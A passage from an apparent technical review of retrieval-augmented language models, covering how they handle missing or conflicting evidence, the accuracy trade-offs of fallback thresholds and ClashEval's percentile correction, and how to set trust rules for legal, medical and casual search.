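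The method scored 57.8% there, compared with 57.2% for the top 100 pages at once and 56.9% for the top 200. It needed about 77 pages on average. The accuracy gain is negligible, so the main advantage is reading less text.

When a group did not contain the answer, the model gave a false answer 54.3% of the time instead of moving on to the next group. Adding up to eight worked examples, including examples of declining, did not significantly help. If every useless group carried the same independent risk, the model would get past one group 46% of the time but past four in a row only 4% of the time. Lower-ranked groups probably lead to false answers less often, so the cumulative risk may grow more slowly. Still, when the researchers reversed the order of the groups, an average of 3.8 useless groups came before a useful one, and accuracy fell considerably.

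Stopping at the first apparent answer has another drawback for facts that change. If the first group of passages includes an outdated page and the second includes its correction, the model never compares them.

A system that declines to answer should also record why. Won and colleagues suggest searching again when evidence is missing, but removing the misleading documents when evidence conflicts. Searching again when evidence conflicts could return more copies of the same false claim.

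### The risk of overcorrection

A system that gives retrieved passages too little weight misses the updated information that retrieval is supposed to provide. Tao and Agrawal measured this trade-off in a method that can fall back, for each token, on the model's prediction without the passage. It does so when that prediction gives one token a much higher probability than the rest and differs from the prediction with the passage by less than a threshold.

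In one example, the model correctly answered without a passage that the United States normalised relations with China on January 1, 1979. It changed its answer to "1978" when given a passage that mentioned a major announcement that year, but the fallback preserved the correct date. The next table shows how the threshold affected the simplest version of the method on Llama-3.1-8B. The distractor test used questions that the model could answer without the passage, and the helpful test used questions that it could answer only with it.

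| Threshold | Correct with a distractor | Correct with a helpful passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78.6% | 90.2% |
| 0.2 | 83.6% | 87.1% |
| 0.3 | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 94.4% | 45.5% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 saved seven answers per hundred from distractors but lost 38 per hundred that depended on a helpful passage. If both errors are equally bad, the change is worthwhile only when distractors account for at least 85% of such cases. A builder who tested the system only on distractors would choose 0.5 because the test wouldn't show the lost answers.

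The full method adds a fallback to CAD-style decoding for the few tokens where neither source is decisive. It is unclear how much the method helps on less carefully selected questions. In the main results for Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy with distractors from 36.2% to 66.0%, but in a check on 100 questions, accuracy rose only from 29% to 31%. When a language model graded the answers, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 52.2%.

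The same reasoning applies to the percentile correction in *ClashEval*. It prevented GPT-4o from adopting about 39 false answers per hundred opportunities, but made it reject about 13 more correct documents per hundred. If w is the share of conflicts in which the document is wrong, and the two errors cost the same, the correction pays when

39w > 13(1 − w)

So w must exceed about 25%. *ClashEval* contained equal numbers of the two kinds of conflict, so the correction looked very good. But in a well-maintained collection of recent documents, most conflicts may arise because the model is out of date, and the correction could make the system worse. A builder should estimate w by checking a sample of real conflicts before adopting any method that favours the model's own knowledge.

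### Setting the balance for different uses

Users also differ in which source they want the system to trust. In *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three instructions: use only the passages, use the passages first and memory as a backup, or use memory first and the passages when unsure. They scored each answer on whether it followed the instruction, so repeating a false passage counted as correct under the passages-only rule.

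Restricting a model to the retrieved passages raised its accuracy by up to 23 points when the passages differed from its memory, but lowered it by up to 17 points when retrieval was ideal. The effect also depended on the model family. With conflicting passages, the restriction raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by nearly 20 points but lowered Llama 3.1's by up to 10.

The choice of rule should depend on how much harm each kind of error causes. In legal research, a wrong answer can lead to a missed deadline or a filing based on a repealed law, while declining to answer usually means the lawyer has to do some extra searching. That favours answering only from retrieved legislation and setting a high threshold for answering. If the model's own knowledge conflicts with the passage, the system should check the passage's date and jurisdiction, but it should not replace the text in force with the model's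 own knowledge.

Medicine needs more caution about both sources. A retrieved dose may be wrong or apply to another group of patients, and a remembered dose may be out of date. The models in *ClashEval* were most likely to accept small errors, which a busy doctor could also miss. When the sources disagree, the system should show the passage and point out the conflict instead of choosing a dose without mentioning it. Declining to answer can also harm a patient who needs treatment quickly, so a system that declines should at least direct the doctor to the relevant record or guideline.

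In casual search, a wrong answer about an old film does little damage and frequent refusals would make the system tiresome, so a low threshold for answering is reasonable. The model can answer stable facts from memory when the passages do not help. Questions about opening hours or this week's results still need current passages, because the model cannot have learned those facts in training. One product may receive all these kinds of question, as well as medical ones, so it should set the threshold according to the question.
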